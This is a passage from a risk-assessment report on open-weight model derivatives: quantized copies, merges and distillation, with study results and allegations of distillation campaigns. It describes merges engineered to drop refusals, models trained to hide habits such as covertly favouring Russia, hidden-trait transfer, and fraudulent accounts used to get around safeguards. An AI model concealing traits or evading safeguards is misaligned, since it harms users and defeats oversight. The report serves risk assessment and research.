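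10a Labs argues from the number of copies that removing originals does little to reduce availability, but it didn't track what happened to particular models after a removal. A partial test may be possible, because the second-largest maker of compressed copies disappeared from Hugging Face after the researchers collected their data. That account held 936 copies, about 11% of the total. 10a Labs says these models persist elsewhere, but doesn't report how many had another public copy. Some obscure ones may no longer be on any public site.

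Because copying is concentrated in a few accounts, removal could be more effective than the average of 2.4 suggests. If three accounts stopped converting uncensored models, newcomers would have to find another source or compress the models themselves. Compression takes a single command, so other accounts could probably replace those three, but a user who can't find a ready-made copy might give up. Removal can therefore reduce casual access for a while. An assessor shouldn't assume that it limits what a determined person can obtain, and a developer who can request takedowns still needs to decide carefully before the release.

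### More reach, but no new capability

Quantization adds no information to a model. The copy approximates the original's calculations and usually performs slightly worse, so the most dangerous thing anyone can do with the model stays the same, though more people can do it.

Suppose 1,000 people want to use a 27-billion-parameter model for fraud. Twenty own hardware that can run it at 16 bits, and 300, including those twenty, own a gaming card that can run it at 4 bits. A 4-bit copy lets 280 more people run the model at home, but they can't do anything with it that the first twenty couldn't. The copy also adds less risk than if those 280 people had no other model, because they could already run an 8-billion-parameter one on the same card. Some would otherwise have rented a data-centre card for a few dollars an hour. For them, the main advantage of the copy is privacy, since a rental company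 has payment records and can close an account.

For the largest models, even a 4-bit copy is too big for a home computer. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says that this concentrates the risk of misuse among well-resourced groups. That is true of people who run the models themselves, but memory requirements are a weaker limit on who can use a model, because someone else can host it. 10a Labs describes a company that commissioned an uncensored 24-billion-parameter model and sells access to it online. It also found 110 applications that mention Telegram, where users can message a model as they would any other contact.

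Counts of derivatives treat compressed copies in different ways. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of open-model adoption, leaves out most copies for home use. That is sensible for measuring how much new development a model inspires, but it would hide most of the effect on access, which downloads measure better. *Darwin Family* (2026) reports that the official versions of one family of reasoning models had about 33,000 downloads by April 2026, while copies from other accounts, mostly quantized, had about 63,600. A developer that looked only at its own page would have missed about two-thirds of the downloads. These figures cover one small family and come from its makers. Longpre and colleagues found a far lower share for quantized models across Hugging Face, though their data include many older and smaller models that don't need compressing.

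### When the developer publishes the compressed version

Some developers compress their own models before release. OpenAI trained its gpt-oss models to work with most of their parameters stored at 4.25 bits each, and the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says the smaller model runs on systems with as little as 16 GB of memory. In tests for *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the smaller model ran quickly on a 16 GB gaming card as long as the conversations were short. People with that hardware can already run the published model, so a 4-bit copy made by someone else gives hardly anyone new access.

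The developer's risk assessment may still not have counted them. Capability tests give the same result whether a hundred people can run the model or a hundred million. To account for reach, the developer has to state what hardware the model needs, how many of the relevant attackers have that hardware and what they could have run otherwise. The same numbers apply to an uncensored version, because it needs no more memory at 4 bits than the official one.

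Google published official 4-bit versions of Gemma 3 a month after the original release, and of Gemma 4 after two months. The second announcement, Google's *Gemma 4 QAT models*, doesn't mention a new risk assessment. Google needed one if the original assessment assumed that users would need a data-centre card, because Google lists 69.9 GB of memory for the largest Gemma 4 model at 16 bits and 17.5 GB at 4 bits. If the original assessment already assumed 4-bit use, the official version changed little, apart from making the compressed model somewhat better.

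The second assumption is safer for any model that fits on a home computer at 4 bits. Other people will compress a popular model whether or not its developer does, and Yvinec and Culliton direct readers to community-made copies in their announcement. An official 4-bit version still doesn't cover every case. Google also made a version of its smallest Gemma 4 model that needs only about 1 GB, little enough for many phones, and a third party could attempt something similar with a model its developer intended only for laptops.

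Reach also grows as people buy better computers, even if nobody makes another copy. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found in August 2025 that one top gaming card could run open models as good as the world's best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. It cautioned that the real gap may be longer, because developers often tune small models to do well on particular tests. Many of the models it compared have about 32 billion parameters and would need 64 GB at 16 bits, twice the card's memory, so the finding depends on quantization. Since a developer can't recall the weights, an estimate of reach should cover the hardware people are likely to own while the model remains useful.

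## Merged models

The simplest way to merge two fine-tunes is to start from their base model and add a share of the change that each fine-tune made to it:

merged = base + s₁ × (fine-tune 1 − base) + s₂ × (fine-tune 2 − base)

The person making the merge chooses the shares, s₁ and s₂. For example, if a parameter is 0.50 in the base model, training on French text might raise it to 0.58, a change of +0.08, and training on arithmetic might lower it to 0.46, a change of −0.04. If each fine-tune gets a share of one half, the merged value is 0.50 + 0.04 − 0.02 = 0.52, the average of 0.58 and 0.46. If both shares are 1, it is 0.54. A program repeats this calculation for every parameter. *Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026) notes that a home computer can do this, sometimes without a graphics card.

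In this example the two changes partly cancel out. Across billions of parameters, such conflicts can weaken both skills in the merged model, so researchers have developed several variants. SLERP (spherical linear interpolation) blends two models along an arc instead of a straight line, so that averaging doesn't shrink the parameters overall. *Towards Comprehensive Post Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Safety Patching* (2024) describes TIES as discarding the smallest changes and then settling disagreements about direction. TIES settles them in favour of the larger change, so here it would keep the +0.08 and drop the −0.04.

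The parents normally need a common base model because the units inside a neural network have no natural order. Swapping two units, along with all their connections, changes the positions of the network's parameters but not its behavior. Two separately trained models will almost certainly have similar functions in different positions, so averaging their parameters mixes unrelated numbers. Fine-tunes of one base still match because, as Crisostomi explains, the original training has largely fixed the positions. Crisostomi also developed a way to realign separately trained networks before merging them, but tested it on image classifiers and lists merging across different architectures as a problem for future work. In practice, a fine-tune of Llama 3.1 8B can merge with other fine-tunes of that model, but not with a Qwen model or the 70-billion-parameter Llama.

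### Joining one parent's skill to another's compliance

Merging can combine one model's skills with another's lack of refusals without further training. 10a Labs reports that people merge uncensored models with others to improve abilities such as reasoning.

There is good evidence that merging can combine skills from different models. In *MERGE³*, Mencattini, Minut and colleagues (2025) merged a model that was strong at mathematics with models fine-tuned for particular languages. The merged models scored 10–20% higher on mathematics problems in each language than standard merges did. The researchers used an evolutionary search, in which a program tries merging the models in many different proportions, keeps the best results and varies them. An earlier search of this kind, with 1,000 trials, would have taken more than a month on one top gaming graphics card. *MERGE³* cut the computation 50-fold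 by testing each candidate on a small part of the exam and estimating its full score from that.

These are the best results of a search that discards failures, so they don't show how a typical merge turns out. But the best result is often the relevant one for risk assessment, because a malicious user can discard failures too.

It is less clear how much merging adds for someone who wants a dangerous skill without refusals. If a fine-tune is already good at chemistry, that person can usually remove its refusals directly instead of merging it with an uncensored model. Merging matters more when the two models have different skills, especially if at least one learned its skill from private data. For example, a company might train a model on its own laboratory records and publish only the model. Other people then can't repeat the training, but they can merge the model with another fine-tune. Crisostomi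 observes that people who merge public fine-tunes often have no access to the training data.

Merging can also make a specialist model easier to use. Heavy fine-tuning on a narrow subject sometimes damages a model's general abilities, and merging it with the original can restore them. Crisostomi cites a language model fine-tuned for bioacoustics (the study of animal sounds) that recovered its ability to follow instructions this way. If the same works for a fine-tune in a more dangerous field, a novice could get help from a model that previously only a specialist could operate.

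### When one parent overwrites the other

Merging doesn't reliably preserve both parents' behaviour. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) made two fine-tunes of Google's Gemma 3 1B chat model. They trained one to rate medical requests for harmfulness on a four-level scale, and the other to refuse "jailbreak" prompts, which are harmful requests written to get around refusals. They then merged the two in equal shares by four methods. The fourth, DARE-TIES, deletes some of the fine-tuning changes at random before applying TIES.

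| Model | Harm rated correctly | Jailbreak prompts refused | Harmless prompts not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% |
| Fine-tune for rating harm | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Fine-tune for refusing | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Merge by plain average | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| Merge by SLERP | 12.9% | 81.2% | 80.5% |
| Merge by TIES | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |
| Merge by DARE-TIES | 0.8% | 85.3% | 72.9% |

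All four merges kept nearly all of the refusals but lost the ability to rate harm, and even the best did worse at it than random guessing.

The two fine-tunes changed the parameters in almost unrelated directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.011 (1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite). But the refusal training changed the parameters four to five times as much as the other fine-tune in every layer. Where one fine-tune raised a parameter and the other lowered it, the refusal training determined the direction 73.5% of the time.

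The refusal fine-tune was also trained on about 262,000 examples, compared with 9,000 for the other. When Choudhary and colleagues retrained it on 9,000, none of the methods preserved both behaviours even then. Three produced merges that rated no more than 10.5% of requests correctly. The DARE-TIES merge rated 20.0% correctly, but its refusal rate fell to 29.2%.

The study covers one small model and one pair of skills, and it merged the parents only in equal shares. A search like Mencattini and colleagues' might have found a better balance. Still, if the size of each parent's change decides the outcome, whether refusals survive a merge will depend on which parent moved further from the base. An assessor can't predict the result from knowing only that one parent is safe and the other isn't.

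### Refusals lost and restored

*Model Merging and Safety Alignment* (Hammoud et al., 2024) showed that merging a misaligned model with aligned ones can make the result unsafe. The Gemma experiment doesn't contradict this finding, because its harm-rating parent refused almost nothing but had learned to answer with a rating rather than to help with harmful requests.

Merging two safe models can also produce an unsafe one. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) describes models prepared so that they refused harmful requests on their own but lost their refusals once merged. Across nine language models and four merging methods, the merged models gave harmful responses up to 85.4% of the time. This was a deliberate attack, and 85.4% is the highest figure, so it is weak evidence about merges of ordinary models. The likely victim is someone who merges a stranger's model in good faith, since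 a person who wants an uncensored model has simpler ways to get one. But the attack shows that testing the parent models separately can miss a serious problem.

Small losses of safety are harder to spot. *AlignMerge* (2025) found that plain merges sometimes gave borderline answers to harmful prompts. These answers drifted from those of the safety-trained parent but often scored too low on an automatic toxicity filter to trigger a refusal. An assessor who counts only flagged answers would record no change in these cases.

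A milder kind of merge blends a chat model with the raw model it was trained from, usually to recover something that the chat training damaged. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) reports tests of such blends for Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, with the raw model's share ranging from 10% to 90%. As that share grew, scores on a test of toxic text fell to about the raw model's level. Scores on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge barely moved, and Qwen's stayed between 60% and 62%. The researchers argue that these merges add no new risk, because anyone can already download the raw model and a blend must be at least as safe as that model.

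The knowledge scores support the first half of that argument, but the second half doesn't follow from them. A raw model is awkward to use because it continues text instead of following instructions. A blend that followed instructions well and refused little could be more useful to a criminal than either parent. The tests didn't measure how well the blends followed harmful instructions or how useful their answers were. The argument also covers only merges of a model with its own raw version, not merges of two fine-tunes with different skills.

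Merging can also restore safety. A model can accidentally lose refusals during ordinary fine-tuning. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) reports that merging the model's parameters from before and after fine-tuning recovered much of the lost safety and also improved performance on the new task, with no extra safety data. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a related method that merges only selected layers. It also warns that the same arithmetic can remove safety training, and describes safe merging of medical models as an unsolved problem.

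The restorative methods help a company make its help desk model safe, but they don't stop someone who wants an unsafe model. An assessment of deliberate misuse therefore shouldn't count them as a mitigation.

### How common merges are

Merges account for 547 (4.4%) of the 12,360 repositories that 10a Labs found when it counted uncensored models on Hugging Face, and most use Llama or Mistral as a base. About two-thirds of all the repositories are compressed copies. Excluding those copies and the datasets, merges make up about 14% of the remainder. Their real influence is probably somewhat larger, because a compressed copy of a merge would normally be counted as a copy.

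Merges have been much more prominent among general-purpose models. Mencattini and colleagues estimated that they made up around 30% of the models on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking by test scores, in early 2025. Crisostomi, a co-author of that study, gave roughly the same figure in 2026, which may not be a new count. Leaderboards also attract merges, because anyone who wants a high rank can make dozens with little compute and submit the best. Merged models make up a much smaller share of downloads, which Longpre and colleagues found had fallen to 1.3% in 2025.

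*We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) found that merged language models were often more popular than their parents. Merges also had 30% more influence on average than other models made from the same parents, where a model's influence was measured by how often people downloaded its descendants. Merges can still make up a low share of all downloads, because a few can be very popular while merging remains uncommon.

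The researchers caution that merging may not have caused the difference. People probably choose parent models that are already good, and skilled hobbyists may merge more than beginners. The comparison also covers only models with recorded parents, and fewer than 30% of the models on Hugging Face have one recorded. Merging is still rare among image models; it was about 35 times more common among language models.

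In a risk footprint, merges deserve less attention than quantized copies for estimating how many people a model reaches, but more for predicting what people will build next, because others use the popular merges as a starting point. Merges are also easy to lose track of. Laufer and colleagues' family trees give each model one parent, so they can't show that a merge descends from two.

### Testing a model without its relatives

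A developer that tests its model only in isolation can't see what merging it with other models will produce, and it can't test every combination. A base model with 1,000 fine-tunes of the same size has 499,500 possible pairs, not counting different mixing proportions or merges of three models. Each new fine-tune adds at least 1,000 more pairs.

Worst-case fine-tuning covers part of the risk from merged models. If a developer has removed its model's refusals and trained the model as well as possible for a dangerous task, a merge that only removes refusals can't add much. The test can still miss useful combinations of skills that the developer trained for separately or not at all.

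How much a developer can test merges before release depends on whether related models already exist. The first model of a new family has nothing to merge with. By the time a developer builds a later specialist version, such as a coding or biology model on the same base, other people have already published fine-tunes. The developer can merge its unreleased model with the most capable of these, and with popular uncensored ones, and run its usual capability tests on the results. The search methods that hobbyists use to find good merges need little compute and would also help a developer look for dangerous ones. A developer that releases several specialist versions at once should also test merges of them, because a merge of two could exceed its threshold for concern even if neither does alone.

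No test can cover derived models that don't exist yet. Suppose a developer releases a general model in January after finding that it is poor at discovering software flaws. In June a security company publishes a fine-tune that is very good at it, and in July a hobbyist merges that fine-tune with another that can operate a computer for hours without supervision. Nobody could have tested the merged model in January, but the developer can test it once it exists and take the result into account before publishing another model on the same base.

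## Distillation into other open models

Merging normally requires models with a common base, but distillation does not, because the student learns from the teacher's output without access to its parameters. A model that needs a rack of servers can therefore be used to train another company's model that runs on a laptop.

In the simpler form of distillation, someone collects the teacher's answers to a large set of prompts and fine-tunes the student on them. A language model generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. In the other form of distillation, the student learns to match those probabilities instead of copying only the token the teacher picked.

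Suppose the teacher's probabilities for the next word are 70% for "Paris", 20% for "Lyon" and 10% for "Nice", while the student's are 50%, 30% and 20%. Training shrinks the gap between the two, which developers usually measure with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If p is the teacher's probability for a word and q is the student's, the divergence is the sum over all words of

p × ln(p / q).

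In this case it is 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.2), or about 0.085. It reaches zero only when the student matches the teacher exactly. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2026), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, give the standard quantity that training minimizes, which also includes the correct answer from the training data:

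loss = (1 − α) × error on the correct answer + α × KL divergence from the teacher

The developer chooses α, which sets how closely the student follows the teacher rather than the data.

### What open weights offer a copier

Someone who has downloaded the teacher model can see the probability of every possible token at every step. A paid interface usually returns only text, sometimes with the probabilities of a few likely tokens. A downloaded teacher also has no rate limit, and no company can notice a suspicious pattern of requests and close the account.

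The legal position often differs too. Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 don't forbid training other models on a model's output. OpenAI's customer agreement generally does if the new model would compete with OpenAI's products, as IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* notes.

These advantages have limits. Running a large teacher costs money even when its developer charges nothing. Full probabilities are also easiest to use when the teacher and student share a tokenizer, which models from different families usually don't. In the best-documented case of distillation between open models, the developer had full access to its own teacher and still used only its text output.

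### DeepSeek-R1 and its six students

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model with 671 billion parameters that writes out long reasoning before it answers, along with six models distilled from it. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company made the distilled models.

About 600,000 of the training samples involve reasoning. DeepSeek had a partly trained version of R1 answer each prompt several times and kept only the correct answers. It checked the answers with fixed rules or by having another of its models, V3, compare them with a reference answer. It also threw out reasoning that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code. About 200,000 more samples cover tasks such as writing, translation and factual questions, and some of these came from V3's training data.

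The full set has 804,745 samples averaging about 5,355 tokens each, or 4.3 billion tokens in total. V3's original training used 14.8 trillion tokens. About half the samples are mathematics and a quarter are programming. Guo and colleagues estimate that creating the samples took 5,000 GPU hours, which would cost $10,000 at rental prices.

DeepSeek then fine-tuned four Qwen2.5 models and two Llama models on these samples, going through the set two or three times. The scores below are percentages. AIME is an American mathematics competition for high-school students, GPQA Diamond has doctoral-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench has programming problems.

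| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (the teacher) | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, distilled | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, distilled | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, reinforcement learning instead | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, distilled | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, distilled | 50.4 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, distilled | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
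| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B, distilled | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

DeepSeek compared distillation directly with reinforcement learning only on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. It trained a second copy of the same raw model by reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards correct answers and there is no teacher model to imitate. After more than 10,000 training steps, that copy scored 47.0% on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, compared with 72.6% for the distilled copy, a difference of about eight problems. Alibaba's reasoning model of the same size, QwQ-32B-Preview, scored 50.0%. A better reinforcement learning run might have narrowed the gap, but it would have needed far more compute than fine-tuning on ready-made samples.

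The gains are narrower than the mathematics scores suggest. The smallest student scored three times as high as GPT-4o on AIME but much lower on science and programming. An assessor worried about biology or hacking has to test students on those subjects, because a large gain in mathematics doesn't imply a similar gain elsewhere.

None of the students matched R1 on any of these tests, so they mainly made its abilities easier to access. DeepSeek's instructions describe running R1 across 16 data-centre cards, while the 32-billion-parameter student fits on one gaming card at 4 bits per parameter. Quantization alone cannot reduce the hardware requirement nearly as much.

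Distillation could in principle also let a student solve problems that neither it nor its teacher could solve before. For example, a company's model with unusual knowledge of chemistry might learn from R1's samples to reason through such problems. Guo and colleagues didn't test this.

The R1 students are now old. Alibaba's Qwen series has reached version 3.7 and DeepSeek's main line V4.1. The students remain useful evidence because few developers describe their distillation in as much detail. They also show a problem with family trees based on inherited weights, which would class all six as derivatives of Qwen or Llama, although what was new about them came from R1.

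### How much of the gain comes from the teacher

A student that improves after distillation may not have learned the improvement from its teacher. Mason-Williams and colleagues trained more than 4,000 networks on images, audio and text. For some networks, they replaced the teacher's probabilities with an even split among the possible answers. This "random control" contains no knowledge, yet frequently improved accuracy more than the teacher did, probably because an even split stops a network from becoming overconfident about its training examples. When students did come to resemble their teachers, they often matched the teacher's mistakes more closely than its correct answers.

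This finding doesn't transfer directly to R1's students. The language models in the study were tiny and trained on Shakespeare, and the networks learned from the correct answers as well as the teacher's probabilities. Probabilities split evenly among tokens couldn't teach a model to write several thousand tokens of valid algebra.

But DeepSeek's paper has no equivalent control. The company didn't train the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on similar samples from a weaker teacher, so the results don't establish how much of the gain depended on R1. Guo and colleagues argue that raw models already have substantial reasoning potential, which the right training brings out. If so, another competent teacher might have brought out much the same ability in Qwen, and R1's release would account for less of the gain.

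### Refusals

A distilled model doesn't automatically learn its teacher's refusals. R1's training ended with a stage intended to make it more helpful and less harmful. DeepSeek generated the reasoning samples for the six distilled models before that stage, and didn't give those models a similar one. Five of the six, including all four Qwen models, also started from base models with no chat training.

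That probably explains the 39% compliance of the Qwen model distilled from R1 in Sokhansanj's test. The model may have never learned many refusals, rather than having lost them.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) similarly argues that unauthorized distilled copies of Claude are unlikely to retain its safeguards, but it gives no test results for any such copy. As with refusals that fine-tunes lose by accident, missing safeguards matter mainly to companies that put the student in a product and assume it has its teacher's safeguards.

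Distillation also can't transfer knowledge the teacher lacks. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (Prasanna, Tay and Westover, 2026) cites Lee and colleagues (2025), who took models trained to forget certain skills and distilled them into fresh students. The students didn't regain those skills. So if a developer keeps dangerous biology out of its model, students distilled from that model are also less likely to have that knowledge, unless their base models already do.

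### Hidden traits

Models can pick up unintended traits from training text. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues altered a teacher model's behaviour, for example by making it prefer a certain animal, and had it generate data unrelated to the change. Student models trained on this data picked up the same preference. The effect was strongest when teacher and student shared a base model, and it mostly disappeared when they came from different model families.

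The explanation may be related to why fine-tunes of the same base can be merged. Their parameters correspond position by position, so moving the student's output closer to the teacher's tends to shift the student's parameters in the same direction as the teacher's. A student with a different base can learn from the visible text without responding the same way to faint patterns in it.

König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, measured the effect for refusals. They weakened the refusals of two chat models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, by varying amounts and collected each model's answers to harmless prompts. They then fine-tuned unaltered copies of the same chat model on those answers and put 100 harmful requests to each student. A control student learned from the unaltered teacher. Their transfer ratio is

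(student's compliance − control student's compliance) / (weakened teacher's compliance − original teacher's compliance).

At the strongest setting, the Qwen teacher's compliance rose from 4% to 92%. Its student complied with 60% of the requests and the control student with 6%, so the ratio is 54/88, or 0.61. Qwen students' compliance rose steadily with their teachers'. Llama students' compliance stayed low until their teachers were more heavily altered. A teacher that complied with 45% of the requests produced a student that complied with only 5%. For the two most heavily altered Llama teachers, which complied with 94% and 97%, the ratios were 0.25 and 0.32.

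These figures come from small models and the most favourable conditions for transfer, since every student was a copy of the model its teacher was made from. Some of the transfer may have been visible in the text, because König and colleagues removed garbled answers but not, for example, unusually eager ones. They also didn't check whether damaging the teacher in some unrelated way would have had the same effect.

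Prasanna and colleagues studied more complicated traits. Their teachers were 14 fine-tunes of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have a habit, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and not to disclose it. When asked directly, the teachers disclosed the habit in 22% of answers on average. Students that started from the same Llama model disclosed it in 65%, measured at the point in training when each student's rate was highest. Students based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama disclosed it in only 18%, although they were trained on the same data.

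Sharing a base model with the teacher seems to matter more than sharing its chat training, because students based on the older Llama 3.1 70B reached 63%. The comparison with the 8-billion-parameter model is less clear, since it differs in both size and base. Removing every training sample that openly showed the habit did not significantly change the students' rates, which suggests that screening the text isn't enough to keep a trait out. Training students to match the teacher's probabilities passed on the habits more strongly than training them on its text, and open weights make that form of distillation easier.

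In a second experiment, a simpler trait did transfer between model families. Prasanna and colleagues trained a Llama student on mathematics and general chat answers from a Qwen3 teacher instructed to love owls, wolves or elephants, after deleting answers that mentioned the animal or anything related to it. After one pass through 16,000 samples, the student still named the animal as its favourite 34% of the time. With 16 passes through 1,000 samples instead, the rate fell to 2% and the gain in mathematics remained. Having the student reword the teacher's answers before training cut the rate to 5%, but accuracy on olympiad problems fell from 77% to 53%.

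Nobody has shown that repetition also blocks more serious traits. A preference for an animal may transfer mostly because the animal's name becomes more prominent in the student, and Prasanna and colleagues aren't sure why repetition works.

Hidden transfer adds little to deliberate misuse, since there are easier ways to get a model without refusals. The more likely victims are developers who use a public fine-tune to generate harmless training data for another model on the same base. If Qwen's ratio is typical, their model could lose a large share of its refusals without their finding anything wrong in the data.

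### People also distil closed models

An open release adds little risk as a teacher model if people can distill closed models just as well. American developers say such copying is already widespread. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, all based in China, of copying Claude through more than 16 million exchanges, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

Anthropic made larger claims in September, according to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026). The company named seven Chinese laboratories, attributed more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July to Alibaba alone, and alleged that Alibaba used them to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7.

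OpenAI followed on 30 September with *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, which describes attempts to extract its models' hidden reasoning. OpenAI linked a core group of the operators to Moonshot. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports 16,000 requests from over 4,000 users and notes that OpenAI didn't say how many attempts succeeded.

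The US government has backed the accusations. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. It accuses six companies of distilling American models and calls the practice the core of their development strategy, "not merely a supplement". It recommends that American developers watch for suspicious accounts, share information and subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers.

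All of these remain allegations. The accusers base their attributions on account records that outsiders can't inspect, and Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse. The advisory also lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1. The list may refer partly to later versions of DeepSeek's models, but GPT-5 would still fall outside the period the advisory gives. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the disclosures don't measure how much distillation contributes to China's AI industry as a whole.

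Tom's Hardware reports that Moonshot denied in July that it had created its Kimi K3 model by distillation. In DeepSeek's earlier R1 paper, Guo and colleagues write that the company didn't intentionally include OpenAI's output in the final phase of V3's initial training, but that the web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. That statement doesn't cover the later stages of training. It suggests that some distillation happens without any campaign, because so much AI-written text is online. China's government has warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tries to constrain its AI models, according to Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*.

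If even a small part of the allegations is true, closed models can supply enough material to train a strong student. R1's students were trained on about 800,000 samples, and nearly 190 times as many exchanges are attributed to Alibaba. The comparison is rough, because DeepSeek discarded incorrect answers and a typical exchange with Claude may be much shorter than a 5,000-token solution.

Closed developers can defend against distillation, though. CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial* reports Anthropic's claim that new defences have cut distillation of Claude by 90% to 99%. Anthropic also admits that it hasn't yet faced a very sophisticated and persistent attempt to get around them. Copiers may also switch to another teacher model. IBTimes UK relays a report by The Information, based on anonymous sources, that DeepSeek and Moonshot turned to OpenAI's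 GPT-6 Astra after Anthropic tightened its defences. No public technical evidence confirms this.

### What an open teacher still adds

An open teacher that is weaker than the best closed models probably adds little for a large company that can keep thousands of accounts running, though such a company may still find one convenient. The American advisory lists gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released with open weights, among the models that Moonshot allegedly distilled.

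A university group or a small criminal forum can't easily run a network of false accounts, but it can rent a server for a week and collect as many samples from an open model as it can afford. The release of a strong open teacher may give such groups their first access to good training data on a subject they care about.

The difference between open and closed teachers is probably greatest for dangerous subjects. A closed model refuses many harmful requests, and its developer can monitor the rest. Anthropic alleges that Zhipu, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, tried to distil hacking skills from Claude Fable 5 while developing GLM-5.3. According to CNN Chile, Zhipu switched to an older Claude model and another company's model when safeguards spoiled the results.

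In that case, the safeguards on one model worked, but Zhipu allegedly found other closed teachers. CAISSI, a US government testing centre, later judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model yet released for cyber tasks. An open teacher is even easier to distil, because users can remove its refusals before collecting samples and its developer can't add new defences to copies already in circulation.

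An uncensored teacher model could write thousands of worked answers on a subject for which closed models have strict safeguards, and a student model small enough to run on an ordinary laptop could learn from them. Worst-case fine-tuning of the teacher would show how capable it can become, but not how much of that ability could be distilled into a much smaller model.

A developer can measure this before release by distilling its model into one or two popular small open models and testing these students on the tasks that worry it most. If DeepSeek's figure of $10,000 is a fair guide, collecting the samples would cost little compared with training the original model. The developer should then train the same small models on samples from the best open model already available. The difference between the two sets of students is an estimate of what the new model adds for people who can't distil a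 closed model. For those who can, the fairer comparison is with students trained on whatever a closed model's safeguards let through.

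## What happens when derivatives enter the baseline for the next release

When a developer tests its new model against the best open models available, its baseline includes the results of earlier releases. Suppose a company publishes model A. Other people remove its refusals, compress it, train it for new tasks and merge the results, and a year later the best of these derivatives can do things that A couldn't. When another developer assesses model B, A's derivatives belong in the baseline because anyone can download them. The higher baseline makes B appear to add less than it would if nobody had improved A. If B's developer publishes it, B's derivatives raise the baseline for model C.

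The subtraction is sound. Keeping B private wouldn't remove A's derivatives from anyone's computer, so B adds less risk to a world that already has them. But many small additions can make a large total, which a developer will miss if it measures only the latest one. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) likens this to the fable of the frog that doesn't notice its water slowly coming to the boil.

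### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI's release of gpt-oss in August 2025 shows how much depends on the choice of comparison. Before the release, an OpenAI team carried out worst-case fine-tuning of the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, in biology and cybersecurity. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could retrain gpt-oss but couldn't build a model as good from scratch.

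The team first removed the model's refusals. For biology, they then trained it on specialist questions and taught it to use a web browser better. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the player breaks into deliberately vulnerable software to find hidden text. They kept a separate set of professional-level challenges for the final test.

OpenAI used its closed model o3 as a reference point. It had judged o3 to be below its "High" capability threshold, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. If the tuned gpt-oss scored below o3, it was probably below High too. The team also compared gpt-oss with R1-0528 (an updated version of DeepSeek's R1), Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking to measure what it would add to existing open models.

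| Biology test | Tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Tuned gpt-oss compared with the open models |
|---|---|---|
| Hands-on knowledge, multiple choice | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published lab protocols | Lower | Slightly above R1-0528 |
| Long answers about creating biological threats | Lower | Level with all three, within the margin of error |
| Finding errors in unpublished lab protocols | Lower | Clearly ahead of all three |

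SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the tuned model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than R1-0528 with web browsing.

In cybersecurity, the extra training raised the score on the professional challenges by less than the margin of error, and the score stayed below o3's. No model could complete an attack on any of five simulated networks unaided. Wallace and colleagues thought the failures mostly reflected general weaknesses, such as poor time management, that training on hacking wouldn't fix.

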